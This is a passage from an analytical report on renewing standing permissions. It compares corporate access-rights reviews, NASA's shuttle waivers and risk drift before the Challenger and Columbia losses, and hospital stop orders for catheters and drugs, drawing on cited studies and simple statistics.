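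Usage is a good guide to whether some rights are still needed, but not all. An accountant may use a right only when closing the yearly accounts. Hospitals have "break-glass" access, which lets staff open records in an emergency, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes it as a recognised clinical requirement. A break-glass right that nobody has used for a year may be as necessary as it was on the first day. Somebody who is misusing a right, on the other hand, will appear to need it. Employees can also keep a right by logging in once a month, which takes less effort than applying for it again later.

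Software can use the same logs without a reviewer. The 2026 paper describes OPMonitor, a system that works out from logs what access people normally use and looks for rights beyond that. It can find excessive rights that a company's written checks don't cover. But a baseline drawn from logs treats past behaviour as correct, so if a team has shared an administrator's powers for years, that will look normal. Outsiders also struggle to test such systems, because companies seldom publish their real policies and logs.

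Redesigning review screens without adding new information has had mixed results. Jaferian and colleagues designed a screen called AuthzMap, based on their finding that reviewers need to see people's jobs, their rights and the history of the access policy. They tested it against two commercial systems with 340 participants, or 430 according to Jaferian's thesis. People were faster with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. The gain in speed is useful, particularly if reviewers use the time saved on the few entries that need a phone call.

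### Shorter lists

Baumer and colleagues' experts rated sorting rights into meaningful groups among the most helpful remedies. A manager might first see all the rights of people who have changed jobs, then those that give access to payments, then the rest. One decision can cover a whole group, such as removing every right held by someone who has left. In the experiment, students who took longer found the review more frustrating, which is a reason to divide long lists. But nobody compared reviewing 160 rights in one sitting with reviewing 40 in each of four sittings, so the effect of batch size on review quality is unknown.

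Grouping also makes it easier to approve many rights at once, so one careless click on a group of 50 renews all 50.

Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to new or altered rights, and Veza's review software can label each row as added, changed, removed or unchanged since the previous review. Leaving out unchanged rights would save a great deal of work, but it would also leave out Anna's old right, because her job changed and the right didn't. The same happens with most permissions that outlive their purpose. A comparison is safer if it also marks changes in the holder's job, manager or department, and if unchanged rights still come up for review at longer intervals.

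Some rows, such as Anna's conflict, don't need a manager because software can check the rule they break. At a financial company that Kern describes, staff sorted rights into 14 classes of task and declared 32 pairs of classes incompatible. A program turned these into 12,295 forbidden pairs of roles and permissions. No manager could remember that many, but a computer can check every employee against all of them the night before a review.

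The same applies to people who leave. A personnel system that automatically ended their access would have prevented the administrator's four mistaken approvals. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, advises companies to consider how they grant and remove access before deciding how much to rely on reviews. The more of that work people do by hand, the more likely reviews are to be worthwhile.

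### Asking for reasons

Requiring a written reason for each approval should slow rubber-stamping and give the next reviewer an explanation. The experts expected it to help with lack of knowledge, errors and exceptional cases, but to worsen the problems of scale and frequency. One had worked with a company that asked for a note on every access right. A user there typed question marks into every box, and the software accepted them.

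Even an honest note may change few decisions. In the example above, Tom removed a right only if he was more than 91% sure that Anna didn't need it. If he also had to spend five minutes writing a reason for every approval, that threshold would fall to about 83%, and he is usually far less sure than that. Writing reasons for all 84 rows would take him seven hours. Writing them only for the five or six most dangerous rights would take half an hour at most, and somebody might then have time to read them.

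Companies can also add consequences, such as telling a manager's boss about an unfinished review after 14 days. The experts expected such pressure to produce quick decisions rather than good ones. Reminders get more people to take part, but reviewers soon treat them as spam, and one expert's colleagues set up filters to hide them. Several experts had more confidence in a security team that people feel able to ask for help. One company set up chat groups where reviewers could discuss unclear cases and see each other's progress. A question in such a chat might have connected the manager and the administrator who each had half the information about the two leavers.

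### Checking the reviewers

Baumer and colleagues propose that companies try to spot reviewers who aren't reading by flagging anybody who finishes unusually fast or gives the same answer to every row. Some managers are quick and some lists are correct, so it would be better to have a second person check a few of the flagged decisions than to reject the results automatically. Reviewers who learn about these rules can evade the first by leaving the page open longer and the second by removing one harmless right and approving the rest.

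Asking reviewers how well they did takes less work. Students' ratings of their own performance matched their accuracy fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the students had no reason to lie. A manager who tells the auditors that he was guessing may have to repeat the review, so the question would work better if a low rating led to help rather than blame.

### Suggestions from software

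A system that recommends an answer for each row sets a default that varies by row. Baumer and colleagues used their results to estimate the effect of good and bad recommendations, separating decisions in which the preselected answer happened to be correct from those in which it was wrong. With correct suggestions, students removed about 80% of the unneeded rights, and 17.8% of the rights they kept were unneeded. With wrong suggestions, the figures were about 74% and 23.8%. The students evidently thought for themselves, which limited both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

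Managers might follow suggestions more closely, because they have less information of their own. Most of the ten experts feared that reviewers would accept any suggested answer, and four doubted that preselected answers would satisfy compliance rules. Even if the suggestions were right for 95% of the rows, the dangerous rows could be among the other 5%, and a reviewer who had stopped reading would miss them. The experiment didn't test this, because every student saw the same answer selected on every row and had an obvious reason to doubt it.

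A system that suggests decisions to reviewers will learn that nearly everything gets approved if it is trained on a company's past reviews, as happened with the first version of Groll and colleagues' method. Training it on access rights that investigators have checked would avoid this problem, but few companies have such records.

Recent work on AI assistance mostly aims at narrower tasks. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that concisely describes what a cloud access policy allows. The evaluation tested whether 41 graduate students and software engineers audited policies faster and more accurately with the tool than by reading the raw code. This addresses the code part of the knowledge problem. Tom would learn precisely what EXP_REC_02 allows, but he would still have to remember that Anna has moved.

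Strutsovski (2026), in *IAM Access Review Automation*, describes replacing spreadsheet reviews with an AI system that looks for violations. He was responsible for quarterly access reviews at Life360, which makes a family location app, as part of the controls that American law requires over financial reporting. In most of the reviews he had been involved in, he writes, managers approved their rows of a spreadsheet, usually without reading them carefully, because the deadline was the next day. His description of the old process fits the other evidence, but he is reporting on his own project without a comparison group, so his account can't show how many unneeded rights the new system finds or misses.

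A detector can cut the list a manager has to read from 800 rows to ten suspicious ones, few enough to check by phone in an afternoon. The risk is that nobody will look at the other 790 again. A company could guard against this by investigating a few of them at random, as it would to test a human reviewer.

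## How repeated renewal changed the view of risk in the space shuttle programme

The people who accepted faults in NASA's space shuttle had much less excuse than a manager who approves an access right he can't decipher. Many were engineers who had worked on the hardware for years, and they wrote detailed justifications and held formal reviews before each flight. They still repeatedly agreed to fly with the faults that destroyed Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board.

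### Why thousands of parts needed a waiver

NASA required the shuttle's systems to be at least fail-safe, so that one broken part would not destroy the vehicle. To find the exceptions, engineers listed the ways each part could fail and the worst possible result of each failure. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit that the Challenger inquiry had requested, describes how they classified the parts. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, and Criticality 1R if it had a backup but losing both could do the same. Criticality 2 and 2R covered parts whose failure could end the mission.

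These parts made up the Critical Items List. They did not meet NASA's own requirements, so NASA had to redesign each one or grant a waiver before the shuttle could fly with it. If a main landing gear strut collapsed on touchdown, for example, the crew would probably lose the vehicle, and the shuttle could not carry a spare set of landing gear. The engineers therefore wrote a "retention rationale", a case for keeping the part as it was. It covered the loads the strut could bear, the tests it had passed, the inspections between flights and the redesign in steel of a nut that had failed in drop tests.

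Once senior managers approved the rationale, the waiver stayed in force, so the list was mostly a collection of standing permissions. Instructions issued after Challenger required re-approval if the part or its analysis changed, which is a form of event-based review.

NASA managers could also impose a launch constraint when a serious problem turned up. This barred further launches until somebody resolved the problem or waived the constraint for the next flight, so an unresolved problem required a new decision before every flight.

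### Six waivers in six flights

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

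In 1977 a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened under load when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA kept the design and in 1980 listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that it had a backup, though it noted in the same entry that the backup ring might not seal once the booster passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall dropped the claim that the joint had a working backup and moved it to Criticality 1.

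As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. Thiokol's position was that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". This is risk drift, because each new burn was compared with earlier burns instead of the original standard of an undamaged ring.

In July 1985 inspectors found that gas had got past the first sealing ring in a booster's nozzle joint and burned the second. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint on the next flight, 51-F, and on those after it, but waived it each time. The Presidential Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last mission, 51-L, which matches the six shuttle flights between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986. The waiver therefore had to be renewed about once a month, a short interval compared with the other schemes described so far. The constraint did not stop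 any of the six flights.

Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it. The head of space flight at NASA headquarters, the manager of the whole shuttle programme and a senior launch official in Florida did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed 51-L. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the constraint and that it was in the readiness reviews. The Commission found that he and his colleagues had not conveyed how serious the problem was, and that several inches of readiness paperwork for 51-L did not mention it.

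Managers at Marshall and Thiokol thought the joints had ample margin as long as technicians took the compensating measure of checking each one for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch before launch. But the air pumped in for the test could blow holes through the putty, and the Commission found that the leak check had become a significant part of the erosion problem. A reviewer who confirmed each month that technicians had done the check would have been counting one of the causes of erosion as a safeguard.

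The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's management overruled them after a teleconference with Marshall. The next morning a joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 flights before Challenger's last launch. This understandably reassured managers, but the record was still consistent with a loss rate of nearly 12% per flight. If p is the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5% when p is 11.7%, so that is the highest plausible loss rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

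| Flights in a row without a loss | Highest plausible loss rate per flight |
|---|---|
| 6 (the launches under the 1985 constraint) | 39% |
| 24 (before Challenger) | 11.7% |
| 87 (between Challenger and Columbia) | 3.4% |
| About 300 | 1% |

The shuttle's first 24 flights, all completed safely, gave NASA some evidence about the risk. With a one-in-four chance of loss on each flight, the shuttle would have had about one chance in a thousand of surviving all 24, so NASA could rule out a risk that high. It could not rule out a risk of one in ten. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times with two losses, a rate of about 1.5%, and a vehicle with that rate would complete its first 24 flights safely about 70% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported that some NASA managers put the chance of loss at 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure from the flight record alone would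 take about 300,000 safe flights.

The decision to renew a waiver should depend on what has been learned since the last renewal. The 24th safe flight lowered the upper bound on the risk of failure from 12.2% to 11.7%, so counting safe returns gave Mulloy almost no new information at each waiver. He could learn much more from the recovered boosters, because technicians could take the joints apart and measure the damage.

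The calculation also wrongly assumes that every flight was equally risky, regardless of temperature. Heat damage or soot was found at an O-ring after four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and after all three colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the three coldest launches all being among the seven with damage would have been 1.7%. This is strong evidence that cold increased the risk, though the test is easier to think of after the accident than before. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who objected, testified that he had been comfortable flying only within the range of past experience, and 26°F was far outside it.

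The written case for the joint had the same weakness as the flight record. According to the National Research Council, the rationale of December 1982 cited 18 motors that had not failed, 10 of them on shuttle flights, as well as eight ground firings and five flights without a leak. These look like the same evidence counted twice, since five flights use ten motors and the other eight were test motors. The rationale also cited 1,076 successful joints on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket, without discussing how its joints differed from the shuttle's. It left out the burned ring on the second shuttle flight and a failure in a pressure test. Nobody updated it when later flights came back with damage, so someone who reviewed the waiver in 1985 by reading its file would have found only favourable evidence.

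### The review after Challenger made the list longer

In March 1986 NASA ordered its engineers and contractors to re-examine every critical item. Each Criticality 1 and 1R waiver had to be approved again at the programme's top level, and any item that failed the review had to be redesigned before the next flight. Outside contractors repeated the analysis in parallel. All of these waivers therefore came up for renewal at once, while the fleet was grounded and no launch was waiting.

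The number of Criticality 1 and 1R items rose from 2,369 when Challenger was lost to 4,686 by November 1987, according to NASA's estimate. New rules required engineers to analyse individual components, even identical ones, and to include pressure vessels, which they had previously left out. In the main engine's pumps and turbines alone, the count rose from 8 to 67. The increase meant that NASA had a more complete list of the shuttle's dangers, not that the shuttle had become twice as dangerous. The Council's committee considered the longer list a worse tool for managing those dangers.

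The committee objected that the rules treated all of these items alike, although some failures were extremely unlikely and others were not. It recommended ranking them by probability so that senior managers could concentrate on the worst. It also found that the engineers responsible for a design usually wrote the case for keeping it, that these cases leaned towards proving the design safe, and that many people regarded updating them as routine bookkeeping. The review meetings it attended had no formal step for approving or rejecting waivers. A waiver went through unless somebody raised a follow-up action, so the default at expiry was to continue, even in the largest review NASA had ever held.

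The review of waivers contributed less to the shuttle's redesign than one might expect. NASA made 159 changes mandatory before the next flight, but it had identified most of the early ones from lists that its engineers and astronauts drew up soon after the accident, before the review had made much progress.

### Waivers nobody had looked at for ten years

After the review, the waivers became standing permissions again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 Criticality 1 and 1R items, only about a tenth fewer than the 1987 estimate. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers, at least 1,160, unreviewed for ten years. Each covered a part whose failure could kill the crew, and the shuttle flew about 60 times during those years. Reviewing every waiver once a decade would have meant about 1.3 reviews per working day.

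NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), a review that followed an engine leak on a 1999 flight, had already found deficiencies in the system for tracking waivers and warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". The leak occurred because a small pin that technicians had used to plug a damaged part of the engine flew out and tore the nozzle. Pins had come out 19 times before without tearing the nozzle, and engineers had come to think of pinning as a standard repair. By the same calculation as before, 19 harmless ejections are compatible with a 15% chance of damage on the next.

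### A fresh look before every flight

Columbia was lost on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. Foam had been hitting the shuttle since the early flights. In October 2002, a piece from the same area of the tank struck one of the boosters.

NASA held a flight readiness review before each mission, so managers had to make a decision about the foam loss within weeks. At the review for the next flight, they justified launching by restating earlier assessments, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody challenged the argument or asked why the foam had come off. That flight returned safely. At the review for Columbia's mission, nobody brought up the foam. When engineers noticed the strike on Columbia after launch, the manager chairing the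 mission team looked up the justification from the earlier review and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. The Board concluded that the earlier review had rubber-stamped the justification.

The Board also described how the burden of proof had shifted to engineers who raised safety concerns. Those who wanted photographs of the wing in orbit were told, in effect, to show first that there was a safety problem, which they could not do without the photographs. Renewal has the same flaw if a permission continues unless a reviewer can prove it dangerous. The organisation can avoid this by asking the person who wants the permission to show that it is still safe.

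### How the list fell from 6,000 to 500

The second mass review followed the loss of Columbia. Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005), a Florida Today newspaper article, reports that over two years the shuttle programme reviewed every known departure from its requirements and cut its waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Most of the old waivers had been in force since the review after Challenger.

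The newspaper had earlier counted 1,672 waivers for critical systems at the time of Columbia's launch, about half the Board's figure of 3,233. Neither source explains the difference. One possible reason is that a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers, so the total depended heavily on the counting method.

Reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had redesigned and procedures that no longer applied. Others were duplicates. Removing these waivers did not directly make the shuttle safer, because a waiver for a part that no longer flies creates no risk. An unused right to a server is different, since a thief can still use it. The number of shuttle waivers fell by 90%, but the risk in flight may hardly have changed. When Kelly wrote the article, NASA could not immediately say how many of the remaining 500 concerned the most critical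 systems.

Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said the shorter list of waivers would keep attention on the real problems. For example, suppose ten waivers cover faults that could destroy the shuttle, nobody knows which ten, and managers have time to study 100 waivers properly. If they pick 100 at random from a list of 6,000, the chance of studying at least one of the ten is about 15%. If they pick from 500, it is about 89%. Ranking the waivers by risk, as the National Research Council had recommended 17 years earlier, would achieve much the same without deleting any, provided that the rankings were right.

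The number of waivers explains less about the two accidents than Hale's remark suggests. Mulloy had imposed the O-ring constraint himself and dealt with it every month, so he had not lost track of it among thousands of other waivers. The foam was on the agenda of the readiness review for the flight just before Columbia's. Long lists may have kept both problems away from senior managers, but the people who accepted the risk knew which problem it came from.

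### Vaughan's explanation

In her book on the Challenger launch, Diane Vaughan tries to explain how such knowledgeable people could accept so much risk. She describes a sequence that recurred throughout the history of the booster joint. A flight or test produced a sign of danger. Engineers formally acknowledged that the risk might have grown, then studied the evidence. They found a reason why the damage was tolerable, such as a limit to how deep the gas could burn, and officially accepted it. The shuttle flew again. Engineers now expected that damage, so only something worse would count as a new sign of danger.

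In this account, the engineers examined the joint repeatedly, and each review ended with a newly signed assessment and left them more confident. Forced re-approval could therefore produce drift faster than neglect would, because a waiver that nobody reviews at least keeps its original conditions.

Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody broke the sequence. The first was the working culture at NASA and its contractors, where people took tight budgets, schedules and acceptable risk for granted and trusted quantified evidence over an engineer's unease. The second was what she calls structural secrecy. Each level of the organisation passed a shorter account upwards, so senior managers saw conclusions without the doubts behind them, though nobody had set out to hide anything. She also argues that the warning signs looked weaker at the time than they do now. Some flights came back with damage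 and others didn't, and engineers who saw burned rings often enough stopped finding them remarkable.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as saying that she tested the charge of misconduct by closely studying the three most controversial rule violations alleged against NASA. She concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Waiving a launch constraint was an ordinary step with its own procedure, and a waiver meant that somebody had reviewed the problem and found a reason to fly.

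### Rival explanations

The Presidential Commission blamed the managers more directly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, it found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but neither told senior officials nor acted promptly. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. On this view, the main problem was missing information, and the remedy is to send waivers to higher levels. This explanation fits the senior managers well, but it does not explain why Mulloy, who had more of the facts, still waived the constraint six times.

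Schedule pressure is the most popular explanation, and it does the most harm where the limit is a matter of judgement. NASA wanted to fly more often in 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the deadline for launching a part of the space station affected decisions in 2002 and 2003. Wind had a recognised limit, and managers accepted a day's delay when they called off Challenger's launch on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds. The temperature of the joint had no such limit, and the next morning the same managers did not accept a delay for the O-rings. Even written limits could be waived. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two of its launch criteria per launch, and recommended a list of criteria that nobody could waive.

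Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex systems, objected that Vaughan attributes to culture what was really a matter of power. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers said they did not think the launch was normal, and managers who wanted to please a customer overruled them. This is a good objection to her account of the last night, but it explains less about the previous four years, when most of the engineers also went along with the damage. Boisjoly's own charts for the teleconference included the reasons it had been acceptable to keep flying. Drift probably explains how burned rings became routine, but it was the managers' power that kept the engineers from stopping the launch when they finally wanted to.

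The programme also lacked anyone independent with the authority to refuse. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. Seventeen years later safety staff were present, but the shuttle programme paid for them, so a manager could decide how much safety work to buy. One official held four roles across different parts of NASA, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

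All of these explanations come from two disasters, which limits how much they can prove. NASA accepted thousands of other flaws by the same procedures, and the great majority never hurt anyone. Refusing every waiver would have grounded the shuttle permanently, since even its landing gear needed one. The harder task was to distinguish the landing gear, which behaved as the original analysis predicted, from the O-ring joint, which had contradicted its analysis since 1977. A renewal form could include this check, which only requires comparing the original requirement with the latest inspection.

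### Renewals, clean-outs and someone who can refuse

The monthly renewals of 1985 were the least effective. They were frequent and punctual, but they lacked three things that might have made them useful: a date or number of waivers after which the constraint could no longer be waived, a requirement for new evidence, and a decision-maker other than Mulloy, who had granted the first waiver. An airline that wants to postpone a repair a second time has to ask its regulator. Under a similar rule, someone else would have decided on five of the six waivers.

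Occasional clean-outs did better at correcting the records. They took place while the fleet was grounded, for 32 months after Challenger and 29 months after Columbia, so reviewers had time and were not holding up a launch. But the two reviews began 17 years apart, so a waiver that became obsolete between them would have waited an average of eight and a half years for review, even if the second review caught everything. By the formula for extra life, a yearly review that caught only one obsolete waiver in nine would do as well. It also took a fatal accident to prompt each clean-out.

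The two inquiries into NASA's methods disagreed about who should approve waivers. The National Research Council wanted an independent evaluation of each case for keeping a dangerous part, but it thought the programme's own managers should decide, because only they could weigh the risk against everything else the programme had to do. Kelly reports that the Board, writing after the programme had lost a second shuttle, wanted an independent body to have sole authority to grant waivers. The Council's arrangement leaves the decision with the people under pressure to launch. The Board's would have taken the O-ring decision away from Mulloy, but an independent body could have received the same misleading rationale if it relied on the programme's engineers for its information.

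The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a loss, but that record can't settle the matter because it is compatible with a loss rate of up to 12.7% per flight. Before a flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded their objections to launching, because foam might again come off the tank. NASA's administrator overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, which proves very little. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, the administrator knew about the objections and had to give a reason for overruling them.

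## Hospital orders that lapse unless renewed

Hospitals can compare two rules for urinary catheter orders by applying each to a different group of patients, which NASA could not do with its shuttle waivers. A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder into a bag. Doctors order one, for example, when a patient can't urinate or when they need to measure a seriously ill patient's urine. Bacteria can travel along the tube, so the risk of infection grows with each day it stays in.

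### Four steps to take out a tube

Suppose a surgeon orders a catheter on Monday and the patient can walk to the toilet by Wednesday. In most hospitals, according to *Interventions to reduce urinary catheter use* (Meddings, 2013), a doctor then has to notice the catheter, realise that the patient no longer needs it and write an order to remove it, and a nurse has to take it out. If anyone misses a step, the catheter stays, so an order that everybody regards as temporary works like a standing permission.

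Hospitals have tried to shorten this sequence in several ways. A reminder, such as a sticker on the chart or an alert on a screen, prompts staff to think about the catheter, but a doctor still has to decide. An expiring order lapses after a set time, often 48 hours, unless a doctor renews it. With nurse authority, the hospital agrees in advance on a list of good reasons for a catheter, and a nurse who finds that none applies removes it without asking a doctor. Meddings classes both expiring orders and nurse authority as stop orders, and notes that nurse authority can bypass every step except the removal itself.

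| | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Doctor | The order and the catheter both stay |
| Expiring order | Doctor, at each renewal | The order lapses but the catheter stays |
| Nurse authority | Nurse, using the agreed list | The catheter stays, though the nurse may remove it at any time |

Someone has to remove a catheter whichever method the hospital uses, whereas the pharmacy can simply stop sending a drug. In Today's Hospitalist's *Putting catheters on a clock*, a researcher explains that hospitals closely control the distribution of drugs, but catheters are general supplies that staff often insert without a doctor's order. An expiry date on orders has no effect on those catheters.

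How well reminders work depends heavily on their design. When Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used the standard alert in its records software, staff removed only 2% of catheters after seeing it. Removals rose sharply once the hospital made the alert quicker and easier to use.

### The Ontario trial

In *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, Loeb, Hunt and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals, all catheterized within the previous 48 hours, to stop orders or usual care. Each patient in the stop-order group had a prewritten order to remove the catheter if the patient did not meet set criteria for keeping it. Meddings classes this as nurse authority. Nothing lapsed at a fixed time, so the trial tested a change in the default from keeping the catheter to removing it, not a time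 limit.

Patients with stop orders had a catheter for 1.34 fewer days on average, and an unneeded catheter for 1.69 fewer days. Unneeded days fell by more than total days, so there is no sign that the orders deprived patients of catheters they needed. Staff reinserted the catheter in 8.6% of the stop-order group and 7.0% of the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the reinsertion rate.

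The effect on infections was unclear. Urinary infections occurred in 19.0% of patients with stop orders and 20.2% of those without, and the margin of error ran from about a third fewer infections to a third more. *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, a summary of the trial for nurses, leaves the infection rates out of its abstract because fewer than 80% of the patients had data.

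The trial could have missed a real benefit. If each extra day with a catheter adds three percentage points to the risk of infection, saving 1.34 days would cut the infection rate by about four points, from 20.2% to about 16.2%. A trial would need roughly 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and one with 692 has about a one in four chance.

Other trials have directly tested whether shorter catheter use prevents infection. *Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections*, a 2025 overview, summarises a review of 99 trials with 12,241 participants, some of whom had their catheters removed earlier than others. Earlier removal led to fewer urinary infections and less pain on urinating. Randomised trials therefore show that stop orders shorten catheter use and that shorter use prevents infections, although the Ontario trial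 could not show both at once. The overview also says that removing catheters late at night may lead to fewer reinsertions than removing them early in the morning, a difference that stop orders timed only from insertion do not take into account.

### Why other studies show larger effects

Meddings and colleagues pooled 14 studies of reminders and stop orders in a 2010 review. HCPLive's *Reminder systems can reduce catheter associated UTIs* reports that patients had catheters for 2.61 fewer days on average, about twice the reduction in Ontario, and that reinsertion rates were similar with and without the measures. The fall in duration was statistically significant in the studies of stop orders but not in those of reminders. This alone does not show that stop orders work better, because a large effect can miss significance when the studies disagree, and such a conclusion would require testing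 the difference between the two methods.

*Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, American guidance updated in 2022, cites a systematic review in which reminders and stop orders cut the infection rate by 53%, whereas the best estimate from Ontario was a 6% cut. Much of the evidence pooled in the review comes from before-and-after studies, which can't separate the effect of one measure from that of others introduced at the same time.

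*Reducing indwelling urinary catheter use* (Youngerman, Salmasian and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the largest such programmes. A group of New York hospitals introduced training, then electronic tracking of catheters, then alerts. In the last phase, orders expired automatically, and doctors also had to consider alternatives and choose a reason for each catheter. Between 2011 and 2015, recorded infections per 10,000 patient days fell 82%, from 9.06 to 1.65, and catheter days per 1,000 patient days fell 28%, from 194.5 to 140.7.

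Expiry probably explains little of the fall in catheter days, which came mainly from inserting fewer catheters. New catheters fell in about the same proportion, from 53.4 to 39.5 per 1,000 patient days, so the average catheter stayed in for about 3.6 days both before and after. Expiry may still have shortened the use of some catheters, because doctors probably stopped ordering the short-stay ones, which would otherwise have raised the average. But requiring doctors to give a reason on the form at the start is at least as likely a cause as the deadline.

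Infections also fell by much more than a 28% cut in catheter days would suggest. Infections per catheter day fell by about three quarters. Better care of the remaining catheters could explain some of that. So could changes in testing, because a hospital that tests less will record fewer infections even if patients are no healthier. *Changing the culture of urine culturing* (Suleyman, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) studied hospitals in Detroit's Henry Ford system that blocked doctors from ordering inappropriate urine tests for patients with catheters. Recorded infections fell by 86%, according to *EMR 'hard stop' reduces CAUTI rates*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders.

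Studies of nurse authority that lack a comparison group have the same problem. *Don't Have a Doubt, Get the Catheter Out* (Schiessler, Darwin and colleagues, 2019) describes a children's intensive care unit in Omaha that let nurses remove catheters under a protocol. Catheter days fell by 28% within six months, and infections fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per 1,000 catheter days. The drop in catheter days is plausible, but a single unit sees few infections, so chance could explain a good part of the fall in the infection rate.

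The newest review, *Effective interventions to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections* (October 2025), adds little about orders that expire. It covers 12 studies, and two of its three categories concern the catheter itself and antiseptics.

### A trial with 79,369 patients

Researchers at Columbia University have run a trial more than a hundred times the size of the Ontario one. The registry entry, which Syfrah (2024) reproduces, describes 79,369 patients in eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals between August 2021 and April 2023. Some had open-ended catheter orders, while others had orders that expired after 48 hours unless a clinician acted, with an alert to staff as the deadline approached. The trial directly tests forced renewal, but the entry, last updated in June 2024, contains no results.

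The main outcome is how long catheters stayed in, which the hospitals can measure reliably. The infection results will need more care. Under the official definition given in MedPath's *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, an infection counts only if the catheter was in place for more than two consecutive days. A rule that gets more catheters out by 48 hours would therefore lower the count partly by excluding infections that follow shorter stays.

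The day after the trial ended, before its results were published, the hospitals made every order for a short-term catheter expire after two days. Orders for long-term catheters, which previously had no limit, now expired after three. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Executing Strategic Change* reports that at its Columbia campus the ratio of infections to the expected number was 1.05 in 2022 and 1.03 in the first ten months of 2023, against a target of 0.69. The change is tiny, though the document presents it as a major milestone. It is also a poor test of expiry, since many patients in 2022 already had expiring orders through the trial, and the hospital introduced two other measures during 2023.

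According to the same document, doctors at the campus were supposed to assess each day whether a patient still needed the catheter, and nurses every shift. In the improvement plan for January 2023, one listed cause of the problem was that teams failed to "critically consider necessity" when completing the review. They were rubber-stamping the reviews, even though the facts are easy to check at the bedside. If an unneeded catheter is checked every 12 hours and each check has a 25% chance of ending its use, the formula for extra life gives 1.75 days. With a 5% chance, it gives almost ten days, longer than many patients are in hospital.

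### Medicines that stopped too soon

Hospitals applied automatic stops to drugs as well. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, quotes a Medicare rule requiring hospitals to set a reasonable time limit on drug orders when the doctor gave no duration or number of doses. The rule allows very different defaults. Under one policy at Floyd, an American hospital, all automatic stops are "soft", so the drug continues whether or not the doctor acts. Under another, the drug ends on its stop date, and anyone who opens the patient's chart in the 48 hours before then sees an alert.

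It is uncertain whether automatic stops shorten drug treatment. After a 452-bed teaching hospital dropped its seven-day stop in 2000, courses of antimicrobial drugs became longer over the next year, and the hospital brought in a five-day stop. But a study of hospital-acquired pneumonia, summarised by Public Health Ontario, found no significant change in the length of antibiotic treatment after a hospital removed its automatic stops.

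Stopping something that patients still need is a much greater risk with drugs than with catheters. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* describes a hospital where patients missed doses of antimicrobials because doctors sometimes forgot to re-order them. Pharmacists began checking orders that were about to expire, and over 13 months they intervened 401 times. Doctors re-ordered the drug in 295 of those cases, or about 74%. The pharmacists chose which orders to query, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all lapses were mistakes.

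The hospital also taught doctors to use a separate long-term order for drugs that patients take to prevent infection. In a before-and-after comparison, presumed missed doses of one such drug, co-trimoxazole, fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. If nothing else changed, accidental lapses had caused at least a quarter of the missed doses. A missed dose does not necessarily lead to illness, but patients take these drugs because an infection could be dangerous.

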